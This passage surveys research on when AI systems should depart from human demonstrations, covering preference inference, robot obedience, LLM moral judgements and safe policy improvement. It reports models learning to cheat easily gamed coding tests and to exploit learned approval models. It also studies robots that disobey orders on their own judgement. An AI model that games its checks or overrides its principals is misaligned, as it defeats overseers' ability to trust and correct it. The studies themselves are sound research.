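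Cai and colleagues tested five small language models on two editions of AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, and on MATH500, a larger problem set. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, but its effect varied widely between models. On MATH500, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 91.7% to 96.4% and lowered a Llama model's score from 73.6% to 55.4%.

The researchers then tried a method that uses a teacher where reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it could barely solve and those just beyond its reach. A teacher supplied worked solutions to ten of each, and the model learned from them before reinforcement learning began. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than before training.

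Counting each model separately, 538 problems were unsolved within 256 attempts at the start. Of these, 226 became solvable, but the models lost 38 that they could solve before, leaving 350 unsolved. The method extended what the models could do, but partly by adding new demonstrations.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@256 scores on AIME. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts on a given problem. The original models may therefore have been able to solve fewer problems by reasoning than they were credited with at pass@256.

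### Building shortcuts from single steps

Artificial tasks let researchers check every step a model takes. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on an invented language in which certain strings of letters can be replaced by a single letter. The model first learned from long chains of individual replacements. It then had to reduce a string to one target letter, and earned a reward only for writing its steps in the right format and ending with that letter.

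Solving the harder problems one replacement at a time would have exceeded the limit on how much the model could write, so it had to find shortcuts that its earlier training had not included. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in a single step.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts became common only after thousands of rounds of training, and the model then reused them on later problems.

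Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. The model it produced tried plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. A successful attempt may contain an invalid step that did no harm, and a model trained to imitate the attempt copies that step along with the useful ones. GRPO also trains the model on failed attempts, so an invalid step becomes less likely if it appears more often in failures than in successes.

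The result also held for Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on a task of simplifying logical circuits. The model had seen demonstrations of single steps but not of the shortcuts that the researchers later looked for. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts at four levels of difficulty where step-by-step solutions were too long. Before, it had rarely solved any of them even in 1,024 attempts. The researchers also tested one shortcut that no training problem had required, and the model used it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

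### Why some models learn and others do not

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its demonstrators depends on what the model can do before that training starts. Knowing each step of a solution may not be enough, because the model must occasionally complete a whole solution for there to be any success to reward.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. In that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Three small models received different preparation and then the same reinforcement learning on problems that combined the operations. The table shows their pass@1 scores before and after.

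| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After learning both operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned anything from reinforcement learning. Qu found a likely reason in Gemma's training records. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

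This also helps explain the result with the invented language. The model never solved the hardest problems at first, but it could sometimes solve an easier kind, which made up 60% of its training problems. It could learn shortcuts on those and then apply them to harder ones. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce solutions that the imitation-trained model would almost never have found, but it needs smaller successes to build on. The controlled studies used small models and simple tasks, so they do not show how far a model can get this way.

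### When the check is wrong or missing

Reinforcement learning is only as reliable as the check it uses. In the coding experiments, researchers rewarded models for passing tests that were easy to cheat on, and the models learned to cheat. For many tasks, such as giving kind advice, no program can check the result. Developers often use a learned model of human approval instead, but a system can learn to exploit that model's flaws too.

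A check can also be accurate but leave out something important. Suppose a developer rewarded a self-driving car for arriving quickly and subtracted points for collisions. Rolling through a stop sign saves a few seconds and very rarely causes a crash. In a limited number of training drives, the car might never hit anyone while doing this, and reinforcement learning would then make it roll through stop signs more often than the drivers it had copied.

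## Can a system tell a demonstrator's mistake from a demonstrator's preference?

A system cannot tell from demonstrators' behaviour alone which acts were mistakes, however much of it the system observes. It therefore cannot rely on behaviour alone to work out what they wanted, copy what served their aims and leave out the mistakes. Most methods for improving on demonstrators instead need somebody to supply a standard, such as a list of penalties or a test that an answer must pass.

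### Three explanations for a lottery ticket

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R scores what the person wants. The planner p is the way the person turns wants into acts, and it includes forgetfulness, false beliefs and every other bias. Together they produce the policy π:

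p(R) = π

An observer can see the policy but has to infer the reward function and the planner.

Suppose Tom says he wants to save money but buys a £2 lottery ticket every Friday. A ticket pays back £1 on average, so he loses about £52 a year. He may enjoy the tickets, misjudge the odds, or plan badly and want to lose money. The table gives invented scores for each explanation, with not buying scored as zero.

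| Explanation | Tom's score for buying | Tom's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He enjoys the tickets | −£1 in money, plus fun worth £1.50 = +0.50 | Take the higher score | Buys |
| He misjudges the odds and expects £3 back | +1 | Take the higher score | Buys |
| He wants to lose money, expects £3 back and plans badly | −1 | Take the lower score | Buys |

All three explanations predict a ticket every Friday. The idea that Tom wants to lose money and always picks the worst option for his aims sounds absurd, but it also predicts that he will go to work and look for bargains.

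The explanations matter because each calls for different help from an assistant that does Tom's shopping. The assistant should buy the ticket if he enjoys it, and save him the £2 if he has misjudged the odds. If he really wanted to lose money, it should give away his savings.

### Any aim fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. A demonstrator's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting money, hating money or wanting to become an opera singer.

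The researchers call three especially simple pairs that fit "degenerate". In the pair (p_π, 0), Tom wants nothing, and his planner produces his usual behaviour anyway. In (p_g, R_π), whatever Tom does in each situation earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. His "greedy" planner takes the highest immediate reward, so he never makes a mistake, even when he drops his keys. In (−p_g, −R_π), whatever he does earns −1 and anything else earns 0, but the planner takes the lowest immediate reward, so everything he does is a mistake.

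Tom's behaviour fits three assumptions equally well. If a system assumed that he never makes a mistake, it would copy him exactly. If it assumed that everything he does is a mistake, it would do anything except copy him. If it assumed that he wants nothing, it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

Playing safe does not remove the risk either. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy for a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017:

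max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

However cautiously a system acts, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have. This is because a policy that does well under a reward function R does badly under the opposite function, −R. The policy's regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

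If buying and not buying are each worth between −1 and 1 to Tom, the worst possible regret is 2. An assistant that always buys could incur that much regret, and so could one that never buys. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other policy can guarantee less. This bound applies only if the assistant cannot rule out any reward function, so to guarantee a lower regret, the assistant needs some justification for ruling some of them out.

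### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

For any pair that fits Tom's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces his policy, and this step takes hardly any extra code. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three degenerate pairs each add very little to that program, so they are all close to the minimum length.

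A sensible account of Tom is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each of his biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced their offers, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full record of behaviour would include the offers, but not how much of each offer was due to bias.

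Every pair (p, R) also has an opposite with the signs reversed, (−p, −R), that produces the same behaviour and takes only slightly more code to describe. A rule that heavily penalises length might still separate them. If each extra bit of code halved an explanation's weight, an opposite that needed ten more bits would get about a thousandth of the original pair's weight. That would help if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect the degenerate pairs to be shorter.

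They describe this last step as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses the sensible account in one symbol. The rule still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length, because the pair in which Tom wants nothing remains among the simplest.

### Watching and testing

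One way to find out more is to tell Tom the real odds. If he stops buying tickets, he had probably misjudged the odds, and if he carries on, he probably enjoys them. This assumes that he believes what he hears and that knowing the odds doesn't spoil the fun. Perhaps he enjoyed dreaming about the jackpot until somebody told him his chances. The assumptions are reasonable, so the test is still worth doing, but its result can't be interpreted without them.

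Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied what tests can add in a simpler setting. A simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, like slot machines, and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. A machine that pays out with probability μ therefore seems to pay out with probability

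ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a machine pays out 30% of the time, and the user notices every win but remembers half of the losses as wins. To this user, the machine seems to pay out 65% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that this user's choices follow the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose machine pays out 65% of the time, if both start with the same beliefs. Programs used to identify the biased users from simulated choices were right half the time, no better than guessing.

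Testing worked for a different bias, in which users ignore bad results more often the more confident they are. When the researchers made an option fail repeatedly, unbiased users soon gave up on it, while biased users kept choosing it. After 16 forced failures, the next choice distinguished the two groups about 95% of the time. But Biechy and colleagues showed that forced failures can reveal nothing about a bias that does not depend on confidence. They also warn that so many failures would drive real users away, and want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes.

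The lottery case is easier in one respect because the odds are public. An observer who knows the odds can tell that Tom is losing money, but not whether he minds losing it.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable planning, which nobody can derive from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions. People make such assumptions constantly and often make the same ones, so Tom's friends may well agree that he is wasting his money.

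A common assumption in machine learning is that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip at random:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

A higher β means fewer slips. With β = 1 and values in pounds, a man who cared only about money and knew the odds would buy Tom's ticket 27% of the time. The chance that he would buy it 52 Fridays in a row is about 2 in 10³⁰, so a system using this assumption would infer that Tom likes lottery tickets. It would treat any regular mistake as a preference, much as averaging keeps an error that demonstrators share.

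Researchers can also assume particular kinds of error. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues assume that people plan a limited way ahead, act and then plan again, which lets a system infer a goal even from a failed plan. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), earlier research found that modelling such patterns of error can recover people's aims better than assuming they are rational. The paper also warns against discounting every answer to a question that tends to trigger a bias, because some people avoid the bias and their answers are still useful.

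Tom's stated wish to save money is evidence too, but people can lie or misunderstand themselves. In the essay *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong points out that asking people which of their statements to trust only produces more statements. He suggests that regret helps people see their own actions as mistakes, especially when they regret a decision and not just its result. If Tom says "I wish I hadn't bought it", that suggests a mistake, whereas "I wish I'd won" only expresses regret about the result.

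A companion essay, also called *Normative assumptions*, describes a man who receives either a sword or an iPhone and says he is happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. If expressed regret is reliable, he prefers the sword. He could still be a hopeless planner who wanted the sword, tried to lie about it and failed. But if he also keeps trying to get swords, the simplest explanation is that he wants them and plans sensibly. Simplicity becomes useful again once the observer trusts expressed regret. That trust has to depend on the situation, since someone thanking a beloved relative for a present may hide his disappointment.

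A correction is evidence about a particular choice. If Tom cancels the lottery ticket his shopping assistant ordered, he probably did not want that ticket. But he might have cancelled it only because he prefers to pick the numbers himself.

The process that led to a choice can also reveal its aim. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, a poker player who calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may have studied the cards and expect to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Looking inside her decision process could show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But to do this for a real person, an observer would have to know what the person's brain activity represents.

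None of these assumptions is neutral. Armstrong notes that almost everyone considers it a bias when a random number changes what a buyer will pay. People find the change more reasonable when the seller's insults cause it. One reader of his essay replied that someone might enjoy being influenced by random numbers, and would then be paying extra for a pleasure like any other. Tom could defend his £52 a year in the same way.

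### Why surpassing people requires a model of their mistakes

Christiano considers an easy version of the problem in which a system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every situation. The system has to find a reasonable description of what the person wants. He thinks even this version remains unsolved.

Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but accuracy alone won't make a system do better than Tom. A perfectly accurate model of Tom predicts that he will buy a ticket every Friday, and a system that acts on that prediction will buy one too. To do better, the system needs a way to identify which parts of his behaviour to leave out. Christiano therefore writes that, for such systems, the "error model isn't an afterthought". He suspects that describing human error is no easier than describing all of human behaviour.

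He accepts that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

Even the chess models that played better than the people they copied relied on a simple model of error, because always choosing the most common move assumes that mistakes are rarer than good moves. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers is an exception, because the checker supplies a standard that does not come from human behaviour. Christiano's argument is strongest when people's own aims are the standard, as in Tom's case. Rules for deciding when to depart from demonstrations often assume some model of human error too.

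### What language models have learned from people's judgements

Language models learn from more than demonstrators' behaviour. Their training text includes advice columns, apologies and arguments about gambling, in which people judge one another's mistakes. The models might therefore have learned the normative assumptions that people share. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the text supplies assumptions that behaviour alone does not. Developers still have to decide whether to trust those assumptions.

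Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested models on 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

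The researchers also showed models 47 choices among groups of sweets and asked which choices suggested the strongest liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. People tend to assume that others choose rationally, and the model seems to as well. Such a system could judge Tom much as his friends would, but could also share their errors about him. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict human choices better.

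### Three questions about reporting a crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) measured models' judgments of what is right separately from their predictions of what people do. The researchers gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. Each prompt asked one of three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, or do you report it? The researchers varied the crime, its severity, the relationship and the wording to produce 1,296 prompts.

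On average, the models answered that reporting the crime was right more than 90% of the time, and that they would report it about as often. They answered that people report it only about half the time. In one case, the witness's best friend had broken into a house to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, but that loyalty would stop people from doing it.

The models' answers followed what they called right rather than the behaviour they expected of people. The researchers see this gap as a possible fault, because a model that gives little weight to loyalty may give advice that seems detached from people's lives, especially in cultures that highly value duties to family. A witness who stays silent out of fear may be making a mistake by her own standards, but one who puts family first may be acting on a value she would defend. The models' answers cannot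 show which explanation is right.

The pattern was less clear in a further test of four versions of OLMo, an openly available model. One version rated reporting as right 84% of the time, predicted that people would do it 11% of the time and predicted that it would do so itself 53% of the time. The researchers suggest that training after the imitation stage may push models towards ideal answers, but the comparison cannot establish this because all four versions had already received such training. The study also did not measure how often people actually report these crimes.

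The models only answered yes or no, so all these decisions were stated choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing games earned more from their actual choices than their answers to earlier questions had predicted. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and carry them out. The models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model that says it would report a friend's crime might therefore act differently in a real case. Whether a machine should report wrongdoing at all is a separate question.

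### The same verdict with different motives

To tell a mistake from a preference, a system has to judge why someone acted, as well as whether the act was good. Wu and Dreher (2026) compared these two kinds of judgement in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. They gave five models and two groups of people (125 and 742 members) a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Each participant rated the doctor's character and motives on a six-point scale.

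The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller group, whose version of the story presented the fraud as a recent event in their own team.

| Rating of the doctor | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted out of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
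| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted out of self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and the models rated the doctor favorably for reporting the fraud. People suspected more hostility in the doctor as a result, but not a greater wish to help others. All five models gave higher ratings for the wish to help, and none raised their hostility ratings as much as people did. In four of the five models, suspected hostility also affected the character rating less than it did among people.

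The study covers one story in one language, and people may be wrong about the doctor's motives. It still weakens the argument that models have learned how people judge one another, because a model can reach the same verdict as people while attributing different motives. Suppose the report ruins the colleague's career and leaves the hospital's billing unchanged. If the doctor wanted revenge, the report succeeded, but if the doctor wanted to protect patients, it failed and a system should look for a better way to protect them.

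## How sure should a system be before it departs?

A system that suspects a demonstrator made a mistake can seldom be certain, because the behaviour may instead reflect a preference. It still has to act, and how confident it should be before departing depends on the benefit of a correct departure and the harm of a wrong one.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a hospital pharmacy trains a system on the records of its pharmacists, who nearly always dispense what the doctor prescribed. The system then meets a prescription whose dose looks too high. It can copy the pharmacists and dispense the dose, or depart from their practice and hold it back. Let b be the gain from a correct departure compared with copying, c the loss from a wrong one, and p the probability that the departure is correct. Departing is better on average when p·b is greater than (1 − p)·c, which is the same as

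p > c / (b + c)

If c is nine times b, as it might be for an emergency injection where the suspected excess is small and a delay could kill, p must exceed 0.9. If b is nine times c, as it might be for a routine tablet that can safely wait an hour, p only has to exceed 0.1. A system that follows this rule will sometimes depart even though it is probably wrong.

To estimate p, the system has to account for how rarely its demonstrators are wrong. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions have a dangerous dose, a system might catch all 10 but also wrongly flag 1% of the other 990, or about 10 more. It would judge 99% of the prescriptions correctly, but only about half of its departures would be right. A 50% chance of being right is high enough for the routine tablet but far too low for the emergency injection.

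The system's confidence also has to match how often it is right. Suppose a correct departure gains b and a wrong one loses c, where c is nine times b. Departures that are right 95% of the time then gain 0.5b each on average. If the system reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, each departure loses b on average.

The threshold changes if the system can ask a pharmacist. Suppose asking carries a penalty q and the pharmacist always knows the answer. The system should then ask rather than depart alone whenever its expected loss from being wrong, (1 − p)·c, is greater than q. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. With b = 1, c = 9 and q = 0.2, the system should copy when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and about 0.98, and depart alone only above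 that. Being able to ask at this small penalty therefore raises the confidence needed to depart alone from 0.9 to almost 0.98.

### When disobedience pays

The formula does not help find p, b or c. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that has to learn what its owner wants from orders that are sometimes mistaken. A system can likewise treat recorded actions as imperfect evidence of what the demonstrators wanted.

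In each round of their model, the human orders an action and the robot then chooses what to do. Every action has features, such as its speed and its price, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The human knows the weights and the robot does not. The human usually orders good actions but sometimes slips at random, and the robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far. Two quantities describe the result:

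O = P(the robot's action is the one ordered)

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

O is the robot's obedience, and Δ is its autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns on average by using its own judgement. A robot that always obeys has O = 1 and Δ = 0, so a robot must sometimes disobey to earn any extra reward.

Milli and colleagues proved that the ideal robot's advantage over an obedient robot is never negative in any round. The ideal robot starts with accurate assumptions about the human and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the orders it has received. Because it can always choose to obey, it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward. They also proved that the ideal robot is fully obedient only if the human is rational, meaning that every order is for the best available action. Both results concern averages,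 so a particular act of disobedience can still turn out badly.

In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot that used a human's orders to estimate how much the human valued each feature became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was best. When the human made more mistakes, the robot could eventually improve on the orders by more, but it took longer to get there because the orders revealed less about what the human wanted.

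In the model, rounds are independent. Nothing the robot does affects the next situation, so a mistake does harm only in the round in which it happens. But in a hospital, a patient who wrongly goes without a drug may be sicker the next day, and doctors who have been overruled may start to write their prescriptions differently. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) treats the problem partly as a Markov decision process, a standard framework in which each action can change the situations that follow.

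### When the robot misunderstands the person

The guarantee for the ideal robot also fails if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the pharmacy system has data on doses, prices and side effects, but not on whether a patient can swallow tablets. When a doctor orders an expensive liquid for a patient with throat cancer, the order looks wasteful, so the system substitutes a cheap tablet. In the simulations of Milli and colleagues, robots that were missing features the human cared about disobeyed too much. Their autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning that blind obedience would have been better.

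Irrelevant extra features had the opposite effect. Suppose the system also tracks the colour of each tablet, which doctors don't care about. It now has one more way to explain an odd order as a sensible one, so it obeys more often than it should. As orders accumulate, it learns that colour doesn't matter, and its advantage still rises to the maximum. It is therefore much safer to give a system too many features than too few.

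Misjudging how often the human slips may also change how the ideal robot acts, because that robot has to balance the orders against its prior beliefs. A simpler robot, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable, acts the same either way. Assuming a different rate of slips scales all its estimated weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The ideal robot may therefore be the less reliable of the two in practice.

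The simpler robot can also check itself for missing features. During a trial period it obeys every order, and checks for each one whether any weighting of the features it knows would make that order the best choice. If it knows about enough features, such a weighting should nearly always exist. When too many orders fail this test, the robot has probably overlooked something the human cares about, and it goes on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

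Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their check cannot reveal a mistake that the human makes consistently, because the robot would take it for a preference.

### Copying where the records are thin

A system can also decide when to depart without inferring what its demonstrators wanted, if the records include a score for how each action turned out. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) proposed such a rule, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. It uses the demonstrators' own policy as a baseline. The system falls back on the baseline when evidence is short, and the new policy has to beat it.

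The algorithm counts how often the demonstrators took each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the demonstrators did. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the best estimated results, including effects on later steps, among those whose counts meet the threshold.

Suppose doctors choose among three drugs for the same condition, each patient's recovery gets a score from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 50 cases.

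| Drug | Doctors' choice | Recorded cases | Average score | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 690 | 0.70 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 300 | 0.75 | 99% |
| C | 1% | 10 | 0.90 | 1% |

An ordinary learner would give everyone drug C based on ten cases. SPIBB keeps giving C to 1% of patients and switches those on drug A to drug B.

Experiments confirmed that flukes like drug C are dangerous. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records for each of several small tasks and trained policies on each set. In one task, a robot had to cross a five-by-five grid whose floor sometimes sent it the wrong way. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the baseline on average but occasionally produced a disastrous policy, even from large sets of records. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, and the learner treated those few results as typical.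 SPIBB's average over its worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, except for slight losses when both the threshold and the set of records were very small.

Caution helped less when the demonstrators were bad. On randomly generated tasks where the baseline was only a little better than acting at random, ordinary reinforcement learning was safe, and it improved more than SPIBB did when there were few records. Falling back on the demonstrators makes sense only to the extent that they are good at the task.

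A variant of SPIBB may take a rarely recorded action less often than the demonstrators did, but never more often. If drug C had done badly in its ten cases, for example, the variant could drop it. The variant has no proven guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of the tests. Laroche and colleagues suggest this is because demonstrators tend to choose better-than-average actions, so an action they avoid is often worth avoiding. When the researchers collected the records by acting at random instead, the original did slightly better.

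For the original version, they proved that with a probability of at least 1 − δ

J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log(2SA·2^S / δ) ) − G

J is a policy's expected total reward, and ζ is the largest loss the guarantee allows. V is the largest total any policy could earn or lose, γ is the discount factor, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and N is the threshold. G is the new policy's advantage over the baseline, estimated from the records. A higher threshold reduces the possible loss but leaves fewer places where the policy can improve. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, a known baseline, and records that the baseline produced.

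### How many cases are enough

In the drug example, 300 cases are not enough to establish that B is better than A. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from the true average. The chance that the measured average is too high by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). To be 95% confident that a measured lead of t over a known baseline is real, an observer therefore needs

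n ≥ ln(20) / (2t²)

For a lead of 5 points on a scale of 100, t is 0.05 and n is about 600. The value of n falls quickly as the lead grows.

| Measured lead over a known baseline | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50 points | 6 |
| 20 points | 38 |
| 10 points | 150 |
| 5 points | 600 |
| 1 point | 15,000 |

These cases show only that the action is better, possibly by just a fraction of a point. If the observer also has to estimate the baseline's average from records, showing a 5-point lead takes about 1,200 cases each of the action and the baseline. A system that searches 100 possible actions for improvements needs about 1,500 cases of each action, because with so many, some will look good by luck.

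Counting more cases also cannot correct for reasons that the records leave out. If doctors gave drug B mainly to patients who already looked stronger, its higher score might have nothing to do with the drug. The pharmacy system had the same kind of problem with the patient who could not swallow tablets.

Decisions that follow one another require far more data, because small errors in estimating each step add up. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) calculated the threshold for a simulated boat that earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, as long as it does not go over. The task has 25 situations and five actions. A hand-designed baseline scored 29.8, and the best possible policy scores 43.1. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that SPIBB's policy would score no more than 8 points below the baseline would require a threshold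 of about 1.8 million cases for each action in each situation.

*More for Less* (2023) derived tighter bounds, under which the required number of cases grows much more slowly as situations are added. For a problem with 100 situations and four actions, a guarantee with 90% confidence still required over 10 million cases of each action in each situation, which the paper calls infeasible in practice.

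Researchers therefore set the threshold by hand, typically between 5 and 20. At those values, SPIBB's formula allows a loss far greater than the worst possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The support for low thresholds comes from experiments such as the grid, where they worked well, and those results are reasonable evidence for similar tasks. Researchers still use the method. For instance, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe policy improvement with a shield, which restricts the learner to actions that meet a safety requirement.

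A hard threshold is also crude, since 49 cases permit no change and 50 permit a complete one. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget:

Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε, summed over all actions a

Here π_b is the baseline, e(s, a) is the uncertainty about action a in situation s, and ε is the budget for each situation. A policy can make a large change to actions with many records or a small change to actions with few. This version outperformed the original in tests, and Nadjahi and colleagues offered a proof that it was safe.

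Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof depends on an assumption that fails for some tasks, namely that the uncertainty about the next step is never much greater than the uncertainty about the current one. If a single decision could lead to any of 100 situations, each would have about a hundredth of the records, and the uncertainty would be about ten times as large. They designed a provably safe version that performed almost as well, but it too needed very large amounts of data before its guarantee became useful. The counterexample applies well beyond this algorithm, because a familiar choice can easily lead to a situation that nobody has recorded.

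### Handing the decision back

SPIBB requires data on how often the demonstrators would take each action, and nobody can write down a doctor's policy in that form. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) considers estimating the policy from the records. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that SPIBB's worst results became considerably worse when it used such an estimate. Their method avoids the problem by leaving most decisions to the people already making them.

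For each situation, the method looks for actions that have at least N recorded cases and whose recorded results are at least as good as the demonstrators' average there. If it finds any, it recommends the best of them. If it finds none, it outputs "DEFER" and the demonstrator decides. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

J(new) − J(baseline) ≥ −(V / (1 − γ)) · √( (1/N) · log(C / δ) )

C is the number of situation–action pairs with at least N cases. Situations the method leaves alone no longer weaken the guarantee, so it can be much tighter than SPIBB's when the records cover only a small part of what might happen.

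The method also evaluates an action using everything that followed it in the records. If an action led to 500 different situations, each recorded only once, and all 500 ended in good results, the method can recommend it. Learners that penalise every unfamiliar situation would avoid it.

Sharma and colleagues tried the method on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, with N set to 50. It deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. Of the methods tested, only this one had better estimated results than the doctors, although the estimate came from old records and no patient received the recommended treatment. A doctor can review a few suggestions properly, which would be impossible if the system proposed a change for every patient.

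Sawarni and colleagues built deferral into the learning. Their system decides whether to give each person a treatment or abstain. Abstaining earns the average of the two options' results plus a small bonus, so a system with perfect information would abstain whenever the options differed by less than twice the bonus. The actual system lacks this information, so it finds the policy that did best on half of the data, gathers the other policies that did nearly as well, and considers abstaining where they disagree with the best one. This resembles the imitator that queries its demonstrator when its models disagree, but here the disagreement is about which option would work best rather than what a person would do.

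To turn this into a safe improvement, the system follows the baseline wherever it would have abstained, then tests the combined policy on data it has not used before. It adopts the policy only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement, which is a deliberately pessimistic estimate, is above zero. If the policy fails, the system tries again with a larger bonus, so it abstains more, and it makes each test stricter to allow for the number of attempts. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, it adopted a policy worse than the baseline no more than 5% of the time. It found real improvements more often than a simpler method that never abstained when there were 1,000 cases or more, but the simpler method did better with 500 or fewer.

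A language model can use the same test. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and returns the one that scores highest. The method in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses more than one answer only if the lower bound on the improvement is above zero, and otherwise keeps the model's ordinary behaviour. Its guarantee of doing no harm holds only as the amount of data grows very large, and covers only harm that the score measures.

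All these tests concern the average result, so a policy can pass them and still make things worse for a minority of people. Those people may have had good reason to prefer the old practice.

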